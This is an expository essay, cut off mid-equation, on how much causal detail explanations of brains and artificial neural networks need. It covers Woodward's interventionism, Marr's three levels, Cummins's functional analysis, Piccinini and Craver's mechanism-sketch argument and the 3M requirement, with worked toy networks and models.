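# Causal detail and functional analysis in explaining brains and artificial neural networks

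## What it is to explain a neural network

A neural network is a set of simple units, often very many, that send signals to one another through connections of different strengths. Brains are biological neural networks. Artificial neural networks are computer programs loosely modeled on brains, and nearly all of today's prominent AI systems, including chatbots and image classifiers, depend on them. There are two broad ways to explain either kind of network. One is to work out what it computes and how that task divides into smaller tasks. The other is to find the parts and causes that produce that computation. Computational neuroscientists, who build mathematical models of the brain, and philosophers of science have long disagreed about how much detail about parts and causes an explanation needs. Researchers now have the same disagreement about artificial networks, where they can read and change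 every part.

### Units, weights and activations

A unit in an artificial neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a fixed number (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. The result is the unit's output, or activation. For example, a unit might have two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1, with both weights set to 1, a bias of −1, and a function that turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If A and B are both 1, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the activation is 1. If only one input is 1, the total is 0 and so is the activation. If both are 0, the total is −1, which the function turns into 0. The unit is therefore active only when both inputs are 1. Most artificial networks arrange many such units in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its inputs.

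A neuron does something comparable. It receives currents from other neurons across synapses, the junctions between cells, and some synapses have more effect than others. According to *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on hardware that imitates the brain, the activation of an artificial unit originally stood for a neuron's firing rate. That interpretation fits less well now, because artificial units can pass on negative activations and a firing rate can't be negative.

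Real neurons send signals over long distances mostly as spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Craver gives typical figures for the voltage across a neuron's membrane. It rests at about −60 to −70 millivolts, climbs to roughly +35 during a spike, then drops below its resting value, and the cell is harder to excite for a while afterwards. A spike starts only when the voltage crosses a threshold, so the information lies in the number and timing of spikes, as *A Practical Guide to Tuning Spiking Neuronal Dynamics for Computational Neuroscience* (2025) explains.

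Brains differ from artificial networks in many other ways. Neurons vary widely in shape, and their synapses rely on complicated biochemistry, whereas an artificial network only does arithmetic. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) adds that neurons store and process information in the same place, while standard computers keep memory and processing apart.

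Brains and artificial networks also learn differently. In brains, synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on the activity around them. Artificial networks learn by gradient descent. A procedure called backpropagation calculates, for each weight, how the network's error would change if that weight changed slightly. The training program then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many times. Some researchers build artificial networks that spike, as a compromise, but *Purin* (2026) points out that these networks are hard to train because an all-or-nothing spike lacks the smooth slope that gradient descent needs.

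### Describing, predicting and explaining

Consider a small network that contains the unit described above, here called the overlap unit because it is active only when A and B are both on. A second unit, the tally unit, adds A and B. The network's output is the tally minus twice the overlap, so this "tally network" outputs 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

A list of the four possible inputs and their outputs describes the network's behaviour, and the rule "1 if exactly one input is on" predicts it. Neither shows how the network produces that behaviour, because a quite different network fits the same rule. In this "difference network", one unit computes A − B, another computes B − A, both turn negative results into zero, and the output is their sum. One can tell the two networks apart by ablation, which means removing a part or holding its output at zero.

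| A | B | Output of either network, intact | Tally network without its overlap unit | Difference network without its B − A unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two networks break in different ways. They also respond differently to unusual inputs. When A and B are both 0.5, the tally network gives 1 and the difference network gives 0. The rule does not explain either result.

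Craver also separates prediction from explanation, using cases from the history of science. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicts where the planets appear in the night sky, but nobody thinks the circles explain why planets move. A barometer helps predict sunshine but does not explain it. Craver's main case is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the spike in the squid's giant nerve fibre. The spike's shape, speed and threshold can be derived from these equations. Craver argues that the equations alone explain none of this, since they describe how the membrane's permeability to sodium and potassium changes over time without showing what changes it. Hodgkin and Huxley conceded that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted equally well. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, thinks that Craver and others misread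 them, and that the model is causal and, in an important sense, explanatory. So people who agree that predicting and explaining are different can still disagree about whether a particular model explains.

### Woodward's account of causal explanation

For much of the twentieth century, the leading account of explanation was Carl Hempel's. He held that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and the circumstances, and so to show that it was to be expected. Woodward's 2002 handbook chapter *Explanation* discusses some cases that are awkward for this view. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. One can also deduce the height from the shadow's length and the same angle, yet the shadow is not the reason the pole is that tall. In another case, a man named John Jones takes birth control pills. No man who takes these pills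 gets pregnant, so it follows that Jones won't. The deduction is valid and its premises are true, but the pills are not the reason he won't get pregnant.

Woodward argues that the bad explanations fail because the thing being explained doesn't depend on what they cite. Making the pole longer lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by moving the light doesn't change the pole. Similarly, Jones would be no more likely to get pregnant if he stopped taking his pills. On this view, explaining something means giving enough information about what it depends on to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

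The imagined change must be an intervention, which sets a cause to a chosen value so that any effect comes about only through that cause. Pushing a barometer's needle down with a finger is an intervention on the reading, and it causes no storm. Waiting for the needle to fall by itself is not an intervention, because the drop in air pressure that moves the needle also causes the storm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out the fuller version of the account. Suppose the aim is to explain why some quantity E has the value e. The explanation needs

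- a generalisation E = f(C) that correctly gives how E would change under at least some interventions on C,
- the actual value of C, from which e follows,
- and, from the same generalisation, the values E would have taken had C been different.

The encyclopedia's example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. Its strength is E = λ / (2πrε₀), where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Doubling the charge doubles the field, and doubling the distance halves it. Coulomb's law, which underlies the formula, also gives the field when the wire is bent into a loop or flattened into a sheet. Painting the wire doesn't change the field, so the explanation leaves out the wire's colour.

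Some generalisations hold under a wider range of interventions than others, and Woodward calls these more invariant. Hooke's law, F = −kX, gives the force with which a spring pulls back when stretched by X, but it fails once the stretch is too great. Newton's law of gravity holds across a far wider range of conditions. We can usually answer more what-if questions with a more invariant generalisation.

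The tally network fits the account. Its output is 0 when both inputs are on because the tally is 2, the overlap unit has activation 1, and the output unit subtracts that activation twice from the tally. Setting the activation to 0.5 would have made the output 1, and setting it to 0 would have made the output 2. This is a causal explanation that doesn't mention the computer chip.

But a description of every transistor would support answers to these questions and to many more. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that Woodward's account puts too few limits on which variables an explanation may use. As a result, it either cannot prefer a high-level explanation to a low-level one or favors explanations that are too high-level. If she is right, the account is a good test of whether something matters to an outcome but a poor guide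 to how finely to describe it.

### Mechanisms, functions and missing detail

Many philosophers of biology think that a good explanation describes a mechanism. On the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. In the greenhouse effect, for example, sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth, which gives off infrared radiation that gases in the atmosphere absorb. The organisation matters too, since the same gases in a tank on the Moon would not warm the Earth. Experimenters can also intervene on mechanisms in living cells. The poison tetrodotoxin stops sodium from flowing through its channels in a neuron's membrane and so prevents spikes, which is roughly a chemical version of ablation.

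A function here is what a part contributes to something the whole can do. The heart's function is to pump blood, and the overlap unit's is to cancel the output when both inputs are on. One can state a function without knowing what carries it out. Functional analysis, which the philosopher Robert Cummins made prominent, explains a capacity entirely by stating such functions. The neuroscientist David Marr separated the question of what a system computes from the questions of which steps it takes and what it is made of.

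All of these descriptions abstract, and some also idealise. Abstraction leaves out detail without saying anything false, as the formula for the wire leaves out its colour. Idealisation deliberately misdescribes a thing to keep the model simple. The same formula holds exactly only for an infinitely long wire, and treating a long wire as infinite causes little error near the middle but a serious error near the ends.

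In neuroscience, abstraction and idealisation can be hard to tell from ignorance. *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* defends the 1952 equations as a deliberate abstraction, which explains the whole cell's behaviour as the product of many molecular events without describing each one. Craver sees the same omission as a gap that later research had to fill. Treating a spiking neuron as a unit with one steady activation is more clearly an idealisation, and whether it does harm depends on whether spike timing matters to what one wants to explain.

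### Two roles for an artificial network

Artificial networks enter this dispute in two roles. In one, the network is a model used to explain the brain. A researcher might train a network to recognise objects, show the same pictures to the network and to a monkey, and compare the network's activations with recordings from the monkey's visual cortex. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) reports that the internal representations of networks trained by backpropagation often resemble neural recordings, and takes this as a hint that the two kinds of system may converge. The resemblance does not establish that they do, because two systems can share patterns of activity that arise in different ways, just as the tally network and the difference network agreed on all four outputs but worked differently.

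In the other role, the artificial network is itself what needs explaining, and no brain is involved. The network is a program, but as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, no human wrote the blueprint for how these systems should do their tasks. Gradient descent found the weights. Researchers know every weight and can intervene anywhere in the network with perfect precision, but they typically still do not know how it performs its tasks.

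Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their behaviour by studying their internal causal structure. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) surveys the field and defines its two basic units, features and circuits. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Ideally each neuron would represent one feature, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for a feature in a direction, which is a particular combination of activations across many neurons. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that produces some behaviour, such as the curve detectors together with the later neurons that combine curves into more complex shapes. These definitions are not settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams,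 Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field needs philosophers as lasting partners, partly to clarify its concepts.

The same fact about a neural network can matter differently depending on whether the network is used as a model of the brain or is itself the object of study. For example, training by backpropagation may be a weakness in a model of the brain, because real synapses seem to learn by other rules, but it is just part of the network's history when the network itself is being explained.

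What does an explanation gain and lose by leaving out causal detail, and is the answer the same for brains and artificial networks? Researchers have to leave out much of the detail about a human brain because nobody can record every cell and synapse at work, whereas leaving out detail about an artificial network is a choice. A detail that is safe to drop when a network serves as a model of the brain may also matter when the network itself is being explained. For example, the exact weight of −2 on the tally network's overlap unit would hardly matter if the network served as a rough model of some cells in the cortex, but that weight is most of the reason the network gives 0 when both inputs are on.

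## Marr's three levels of analysis

Much of the argument about how much detail an explanation of the brain needs goes back to David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his posthumous book *Vision*, Marr (1982) held that completely understanding a machine that processes information requires explaining it at three levels. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns which representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns how its physical parts carry out those steps.

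### Where the levels came from

Marr at first held nearly the opposite view. In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists obtained striking results by recording from single neurons. Horace Barlow found cells in the frog's retina that fire most strongly when a small dark disc moves back and forth, and a frog that sees such a disc turns towards it and snaps. In 1972 Barlow proposed that describing how single nerve cells respond to and influence one another is enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system.

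According to *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr once believed that the truth was "basically neural". In 1969 he proposed that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, is a memory for motor skills, in which each of 15 million cells can learn more than 200 patterns. The theory later disappointed him because, even if correct, it didn't explain how to program a mechanical arm. He had a similar complaint about the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. Finding one would show that it exists, but not why the brain has it or how to build one from other cells.

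Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, traces the levels to a paper on fly vision that he wrote with Werner Reichardt. They distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Marr and Poggio (1976) then proposed four "nearly independent" levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed them as components such as transistors and synapses, mechanisms such as adders and memories, algorithms, and the computation itself. *Vision* merges the bottom two, and in *Representing Visual Information* Marr used only two levels. So the number of levels mattered less to him than the distinction between what a system computes and how it does so.

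### The cash register

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register, which combines the prices of the goods into a bill. At the computational level, the register performs addition, which maps two numbers to a third, such as 37 and 5 to 42. The properties of addition do not depend on how the numbers are written.

The computational level also has to say why the register adds and doesn't, for instance, multiply. Marr's answer is that we expect a bill to obey four rules:

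- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as the something alone (zero).
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier doesn't affect the total (commutativity).
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately doesn't affect the total (associativity).
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall (inverses).

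Multiplication fails the first rule, because putting "nothing" in the basket would make the whole bill zero. Marr says it is a theorem that these conditions define addition, but the abstract properties in brackets are not enough on their own. A register that cubed the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would have all four properties, and it would charge about $1.26 for two $1 items. Taken literally, the third rule does exclude this register, because someone who pays $1 for each of two piles has spent $2, so the joint bill must also be $2. But that reading relies on the fact that payments add up. The reason for adding therefore lies partly in the world around the register, and taking the machine apart would not reveal it.

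At the algorithmic level, the register needs a representation of numbers and a procedure that works on it. To add 37 and 5 in decimal, it adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1, which turns the 3 into a 4. In binary, which uses powers of two, 37 is 100101 and 5 is 101. The procedure is similar except that a carry happens at two instead of ten. The result is 101010, which is also 42, but reaching it takes two carries instead of one. The representation also affects which facts are easy to see. Whether a number is a power of two is obvious from its binary numeral but not from its decimal one, and the reverse is true for powers of ten.

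The implementation level covers the physical parts. A mechanical register might use ten-position wheels, each of which advances the next by one as it passes from 9 to 0, while an electronic register uses transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same decimal procedure as either machine. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

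### Why Marr starts at the top

Algorithms and mechanisms are easier to observe than reasons, but Marr thought the computational level mattered most. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Spelled out, his argument is roughly this:

1. Perception is the task of working out facts about the world from signals such as images.
2. Which computations perception involves depends more on this task than on the hardware that performs it.
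3. Wiring can show how a neuron comes to respond as it does, but not why it should respond that way, just as the structure of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.
4. An algorithm is easier to understand for someone who knows what problem it solves.
5. So the study of neurons alone can't explain perception, and researchers should begin with the problem.

Marr's evidence for the third premise comes from the retina. Retinal ganglion cells send signals from the eye towards the brain. Each cell's receptive field is the patch of the image that affects its firing. In many of these cells, light in the centre of the patch has the opposite effect to light in the ring around it. Anatomists can find the connections responsible, but this doesn't explain why an eye would have such cells.

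An edge in a row of brightness values, such as 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, can be found by adding the two neighbours of each inner value and subtracting twice the value itself. The results are 0, 6, −6 and 0. They are zero where the brightness is even and change sign at the edge, and adding the same amount of light everywhere leaves them unchanged. Edges in an image often coincide with the boundaries of objects, so this operation is a good first step towards finding objects. Marr thought that the retina computes roughly ∇²G \* I, where I is the image, G blurs it, and ∇² is the two-dimensional version of the operation above. We would expect a cell that does this to respond in opposite ways to light in the centre of its field and light in the surrounding ring.

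The premises support the claim that studying neurons is not enough. They give weaker support to the advice about where to begin, because that advice also assumes that researchers can identify the problem correctly before they look inside. Marr himself did not always manage this. He once suggested how neurons in the retina might carry out a theory of colour vision that separates gradual changes in lighting from sharp changes in surfaces. By the time he wrote *Vision*, he no longer thought this was a correct analysis of colour vision or of the retina, though he still admired its style. The comparison with flight is also limited, because aerodynamics applies to bats and aeroplanes too and so can't explain by itself how a bird flies.

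Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, think that Marr was too optimistic about how easily researchers can spot the relevant facts about the environment. But they defend his view that those facts explain something. Their example is the neural integrator, a network in the brainstem that helps move the eyes to the right position. Its inputs encode the eyes' velocity v and its output encodes their position E. Position is the starting position plus the velocity summed over time:

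E(t) = E(0) + ∫₀ᵗ v(s) ds

If the eyes turn right at 200 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second, they end up 10 degrees further right. The network integrates its inputs because the change in the eyes' position is the integral of their velocity. If it multiplied or factorised its inputs instead, the eyes would move to the wrong position.

On Bechtel and Shagrir's account, the computational level adds this link to the environment, and the other two levels make contributions of their own that neither replace it nor replace each other. The algorithmic level adds the organisation of the parts. The same parts in a different arrangement would do something else, and some arrangements give the same result with quite different parts. The implementation level identifies the actual parts and shows whether they meet the conditions the algorithm needs. Many features of the behaviour also come from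 details at this level.

### Levels of analysis and levels of organisation

Neuroscientists also use "level" to mean a level of organisation, where things at one level are parts of things at the next, as molecules are parts of cells and cells are parts of circuits. Marr's levels of analysis are different questions about the same thing, so they need not be related as part to whole. For example, the wheels in the cash register are not parts of addition, although they are parts of the machine.

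Levels of analysis and levels of organisation are easy to confuse because explaining how something works often means looking at its smaller parts. Marr's 1976 list mixes the two. Its "mechanisms" and "components" are at different levels of organisation, since a mechanism such as an adder is made of components such as transistors. *Marr's three levels*, a later re-evaluation of his account, argues that his notion of a level conflates changes of grain (how finely one describes a thing) with changes of contextual function (what the thing does within a larger system).

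A binary cash register shows the difference. To add two binary digits, it has to write 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and carry 1 when both are. The tally network from the previous section does the first job, and its overlap unit does the second. A register could contain such networks as parts, and someone studying the whole register would treat them as details of implementation. But all of Marr's questions also apply to the small network. It computes whether exactly one input is on, because the register needs this to add in binary. It does this with a tally and an overlap, whereas the difference network would use two subtractions. Its units could be electronic circuits or something else. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a blog post on the philosophy of the brain, makes the same point about systems, areas, networks and neurons. At any of these levels, one may ask what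 a thing does and how something implements it.

Bechtel and Shagrir describe a case from molecular biology in which two molecules in a cell, X and Y, inhibit each other. A high level of X keeps Y too low to suppress X, so the state sustains itself. The same is true with X and Y reversed. Using computer models, Tyson and his collaborators showed that, under a broad range of conditions, this arrangement can act as a switch that needs a high input to turn on and turns off only when the input falls much lower. With made-up numbers, it might turn on at 8 and off at 3, so at an input of 5 its state depends on whether it was already on. Such a switch helps the cell make normally reversible processes run in a fixed order.

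Everything in this example is molecular, yet one can still ask what the switch is for, how the arrangement works and which molecules it uses. The implementation level can also include things much larger than a molecule, such as a network of many neurons. Marr thought that a network with two stable states must be part of the reason why the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube, seems to flip between two orientations.

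### Are the levels independent?

Marr wrote that the levels are "coupled, but only loosely". In the imaginary conversation that closes his *Vision* (1982), a sceptic asks whether the levels are really independent, and Marr answers "Not really". Independence can mean at least three things, and the evidence differs for each.

**Logical independence** would mean that the facts at one level don't determine the facts at another. Higher-level facts largely don't determine lower-level ones. A cash register that adds may use decimal or binary, and a decimal register may use wheels or transistors. But lower-level facts mostly do determine higher-level ones. If we know everything the wheels do and which position stands for which digit, we also know the steps and the function, though not why the machine adds, since an identical machine could count votes.

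**Methodological independence** would mean that researchers can work out one level without studying the others. Marr's work on stereo vision gives this some support. Our eyes see the world from slightly different positions, and to judge depth the brain has to match items in one eye's image with items in the other's. Marr and Poggio drew two rules from the physical world. Each item gets only one match, because it can be in only one place at a time, and depth changes smoothly almost everywhere, because matter is cohesive. They published an algorithm that used these rules in 1976, but later concluded, mainly because of perceptual experiments, that the brain uses a different one. In 1979 they proposed a second algorithm that fitted the evidence better, and they kept the same computational theory.

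Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski (1988), in *What Is Computational Neuroscience?*, doubt that this strategy will make much progress without biology. They argue that the space of possible computations is vast, and that psychology and engineering alone don't narrow it down enough. Evolution also has to modify what already exists, so the brain's solution may look nothing like a clever engineer's.

Speed is another limit. Events in neurons take milliseconds, while events in silicon take nanoseconds. At one step per event, a million steps in a row would take a chip a thousandth of a second and a neuron nearly 17 minutes. An animal running from a predator can't wait that long, so brains have to do many things in parallel.

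Marr placed the choice between serial and parallel processing at the algorithmic level, since one can rewrite any parallel program as a serial one. Churchland and colleagues accept that a serial computer could simulate the brain's computations, but not necessarily at a comparable speed. This part of the dispute is therefore largely about whether speed is part of the problem, and for an animal it clearly is. Marr accepted that hardware affects the choice of algorithm. His 1976 example was the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. Someone computing it with fast digital memory and multipliers would use a different algorithm from someone using a laser and photographic plates.

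Marr's view faces a harder problem if the hardware also affects which function the brain computes. The sceptic in *Vision* imagines two theories of some process, and supposes that neurons can easily implement only the worse one. Marr thought this had probably happened with shape from shading. His colleague Horn had found equations that let a computer recover the shape of a surface from its shading in simple cases, but people are not very good at this task and may rely on crude assumptions. Marr replied that Horn's work was probably still indispensable background for discovering the "poor man's version" that people use.

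That may be true, but it defends the work only as preparation. As Bechtel and Shagrir note, Marr's computational theories are meant to describe the function the brain actually computes, whereas Bayesian models of cognition (which treat thinking as updating beliefs by the rules of probability) describe the function it should compute. By this standard, Horn's equations are not a computational theory of human vision, and one can't find that theory just by studying the problem. It can be sensible to begin research at the computational level, but that doesn't justify ignoring the hardware.

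**Explanatory independence** means that a single level can explain something by itself. Marr believed this about some phenomena, though not about whole systems. People can match any colour with a mixture of three primaries, mainly because their eyes have three types of cone, the cells that respond to colour. This explanation is at the implementation level, and knowing what colour vision is for would add little to it. But few people would accept an explanation of the Necker cube that mentioned only neurons and not the fact that the drawing fits two different cubes.

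The answers to Woodward's what-if questions come from different levels. If people had four types of cone, three primaries would probably no longer be enough to match every color. If the drawing of the Necker cube left out the edges that a solid cube would hide, one of its two interpretations would lose most of its appeal, even with no change to the brain.

Marr thought a complete understanding required all three levels, so his view is less extreme than the word "independent" suggests. Some philosophers still think it separates the levels too much. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), defenders of mechanistic explanation regard the levels as different abstractions from one integrated model of a mechanism. Bechtel and Shagrir's argument doesn't settle this disagreement, because a level can add something the others lack without being able to explain anything alone.

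### Learning and evolution

In 2012 Poggio thought it was time to emphasise the connections between levels again, and to add two more levels. He put learning and development above computation, and evolution above learning. He reasoned that someone who knows how a system learns to recognise objects can build a machine that does the same, even without understanding the algorithm the machine ends up using. He suggested that one could even regard the learning procedure and its starting assumptions as a deeper description than the details of what the system learns.

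In the same paper, Poggio called deep learning networks (artificial networks with many layers) probably "just a distraction". That prediction now looks wrong, but the success of these networks fits his point about learning, because engineers can train them without knowing how they will do their tasks. Knowing how to train a system may not amount to understanding it, though, and Poggio wrote that full understanding requires every level.

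Poggio printed two objections from colleagues alongside his proposal. Keith Nishihara pointed out that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so it might belong next to vision rather than above it. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution is just another learning algorithm, and he could not see how anyone could completely describe a system at the "learning" level.

These objections seem right if Marr's levels are questions about what a system does now. Learning and evolution explain how the system came to do it, which can help show why its function suits its task. But suppose an engineer designs one cash register, a training program produces another from thousands of old bills, and the two have identical parts and connections. If both were used in the same shop, Marr's three questions would have the same answers for each, despite their different histories.

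## Is functional analysis an incomplete description of a mechanism?

Psychologists usually explain people's abilities without mentioning neurons. For example, they might propose that people store a list in memory, search through it and compare each item with the one in front of them. Many philosophers think such an explanation can be complete, and of a different kind from the ones neuroscientists give. Defenders of mechanistic explanation think it is an unfinished description of a mechanism in the brain.

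### Cummins's functional analysis

The first view draws heavily on Robert Cummins's 1983 book *The Nature of Psychological Explanation*. Cummins explains a system's capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and giving the "program" that combines them. A child's ability to divide might consist of abilities such as copying numbers, multiplying and adding, used in the right order. Weiskopf (2011) discusses and partly defends Cummins's book in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*.

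Another of Cummins's examples is the afterimage left by a bright light, which seems to shrink as you walk towards the wall you see it against. He analyses this into the abilities to tell whether an object is present, register the size of its image on the retina, judge its distance, and work out its size from the image size and distance. The afterimage always covers the same patch of retina. If that patch spans 2 degrees, it matches an object about 7 cm wide on a wall 2 metres away, but only 3.5 cm wide at 1 metre.

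All these abilities belong to the whole person, not to parts of the brain. Cummins thought such an analysis seemed to place no constraints on how the system divides into parts. But he wanted independent evidence for each of the simpler abilities. If a child can divide but can't multiply, the analysis above is wrong for that child.

### Sketches and how-possibly models

Craver thinks that this account doesn't do enough to separate how a system might work from how it does work. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. In Craver's terms, a how-possibly model is a loosely constrained conjecture about a mechanism. A how-plausibly model fits what researchers know about the mechanism's parts, and a how-actually model describes its real parts, activities and organisation.

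Models also differ in how much they leave out. A mechanism sketch has gaps, sometimes hidden behind "filler" words such as "encode" or "process". An ideally complete description includes everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. Mechanism schemas fall between the two. Craver doesn't recommend complete descriptions for everyday use because they would be too unwieldy to learn anything from.

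Weiskopf points out that the two scales measure different things. Moving from how-possibly to how-actually is mostly a matter of gathering evidence, because a guess may turn out to be true. The scale from sketch to complete description concerns accuracy, but it doesn't distinguish being wrong from being coarse. A model that divides the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, into three parts is coarse but correct, whereas a model that includes a part that doesn't exist is wrong, however detailed it is.

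### Piccinini and Craver's argument

In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, Piccinini and Craver (2011) make the best-known case against treating psychological explanation as a separate kind of explanation. They argue that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, which become full mechanistic explanations once someone fills in the missing structure. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post about the paper, Piccinini calls functional analyses "elliptical" mechanistic explanations.

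Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, separates three claims in their position, and Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, reconstructs part of the reasoning. Put together, the argument is roughly this:

1. A functional analysis and a mechanistic explanation of the same capacity both describe the organised activities that produce it.
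2. Explanations that describe the same kind of dependence belong to the same kind.
3. So functional analysis is not a distinct kind of explanation.
4. Every activity needs something that performs it, and what a thing can do depends on its structure. So a description of the activities alone is incomplete.
5. Adding the missing structure turns a functional analysis into a mechanistic explanation. So functional analysis is already a kind of mechanistic explanation, with parts left out.
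6. A good mechanistic explanation describes the relevant structure. So a functional analysis, taken alone, is an unsatisfactory sketch.

The fourth premise is hard to deny if it means only that searching a memory requires something that does the searching. But this doesn't show that every explanation has to mention that thing. An explanation can leave out something real when the answer doesn't depend on it. For example, the formula for a wire's electric field leaves out the wire's colour. So the sixth step needs a further reason to think the structure is relevant.

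*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* identifies a related problem in Piccinini and Craver's argument. Their key premise is about what functional analyses are, but they support it partly with claims about what functional analyses should be. Barberis objects to the sixth step because leaving out structure can make an explanation more general.

### The 3M requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turn the demand for real parts into a test for mathematical models. They call it the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. As Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, reports, it has two clauses. In a successful explanatory model,

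- (a) the variables correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon, and
- (b) the dependencies between these variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations between the mechanism's components.

Kaplan has explained that 3M requires only that at least one variable in a model match a part of the mechanism and at least one dependency match a causal relation. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, add that 3M doesn't require a model to include every detail or imply that a model with more detail explains more. The requirement only separates models that give some information about the mechanism from "phenomenal" models, which describe what the mechanism does but not how it does it.

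Siegel and Craver also limit 3M to constitutive explanations, which show how the parts of a system produce the behaviour of the whole. It doesn't apply to etiological explanations, which cite earlier causes. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It helps explain etiologically why the balloon popped, because the rise in temperature was a cause. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only describes that expansion. A constitutive explanation would show how the gas molecules produce it.

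### Three models

Kaplan and Craver use two main examples, and Craver's earlier work on the Hodgkin-Huxley equations provides a third.

**The difference-of-Gaussians model** describes how a retinal ganglion cell responds to light in different parts of its receptive field. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped curve. The model subtracts a wide, low Gaussian for the surround from a narrow, tall one for the centre, which gives a shape similar to Marr's ∇²G. For a disc of light of radius r in the middle of the field, the predicted response is

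R(r) = A(1 − e^(−r²/a²)) − B(1 − e^(−r²/b²))

where A and B are the strengths of the centre and surround, and a and b are their widths. If A = 1, B = 0.8, a = 1 and b = 3, the response is 0.72 to a disc of radius 1.5 and 0.49 to a disc of radius 3. It approaches 0.20 as the disc grows further. So the cell responds more weakly to a large disc than to a small one, as many ganglion cells do.

If this formula is only a curve fitted to recordings, nothing in it represents whatever does the subtracting. Researchers have to find the cells that carry the centre and surround signals and show how those signals combine. In the vertebrate retina, the centre signal runs from the light receptors through bipolar cells to the ganglion cell, while horizontal cells spread signals sideways and contribute much of the surround. If A stands for the direct route and B for the sideways route, the same formula arguably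 meets 3M. It also makes the new prediction that blocking the horizontal cells should reduce B much more than A. Whether a model explains can therefore depend on how scientists interpret its symbols, even when the mathematics stays the same.

**The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model** is about finger coordination. If people wag both index fingers from side to side in parallel and gradually speed up, at some point they involuntarily switch to moving them in mirror image. People who start in mirror image don't switch to parallel. The model describes this with one variable, φ, the difference in phase between the fingers. It is 0 for mirror-image movement and π for parallel movement, and it changes according to

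dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Both patterns make the right-hand side zero, so either can persist if nothing disturbs it. Near the parallel pattern, a small deviation δ changes at the rate (a − 4b)δ, so it dies out only if b exceeds a/4. Near the mirror-image pattern, the rate is −(a + 4b)δ, so deviations always die out when a and b are positive. The model assumes that b falls relative to a as the fingers speed up. If a stays at 1 and b falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the rate near the parallel pattern changes from −δ to 0.2δ, so that pattern becomes unstable and the fingers shift to the mirror-image one.

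The phase difference φ is a feature of the behaviour, not a part of the mechanism that produces it, and the constants a and b don't stand for identified parts. By Siegel and Craver's distinction, the model might still help explain why someone's fingers switched at a certain moment, since speeding up caused the switch. But it doesn't explain how the nervous system coordinates the fingers. That would require identifying the motor areas and pathways that link the two hands, and showing how their interaction changes with speed. Kaplan argues in *Moving parts* that the mathematics of dynamics describes the timing of activities in a mechanism well. If so, researchers could keep the equation and make it part of a fuller explanation.

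**The Hodgkin-Huxley equations** already contain some real parts and causes. The sodium current, for example, is

I_Na = G_Na m³h (V − V_Na)

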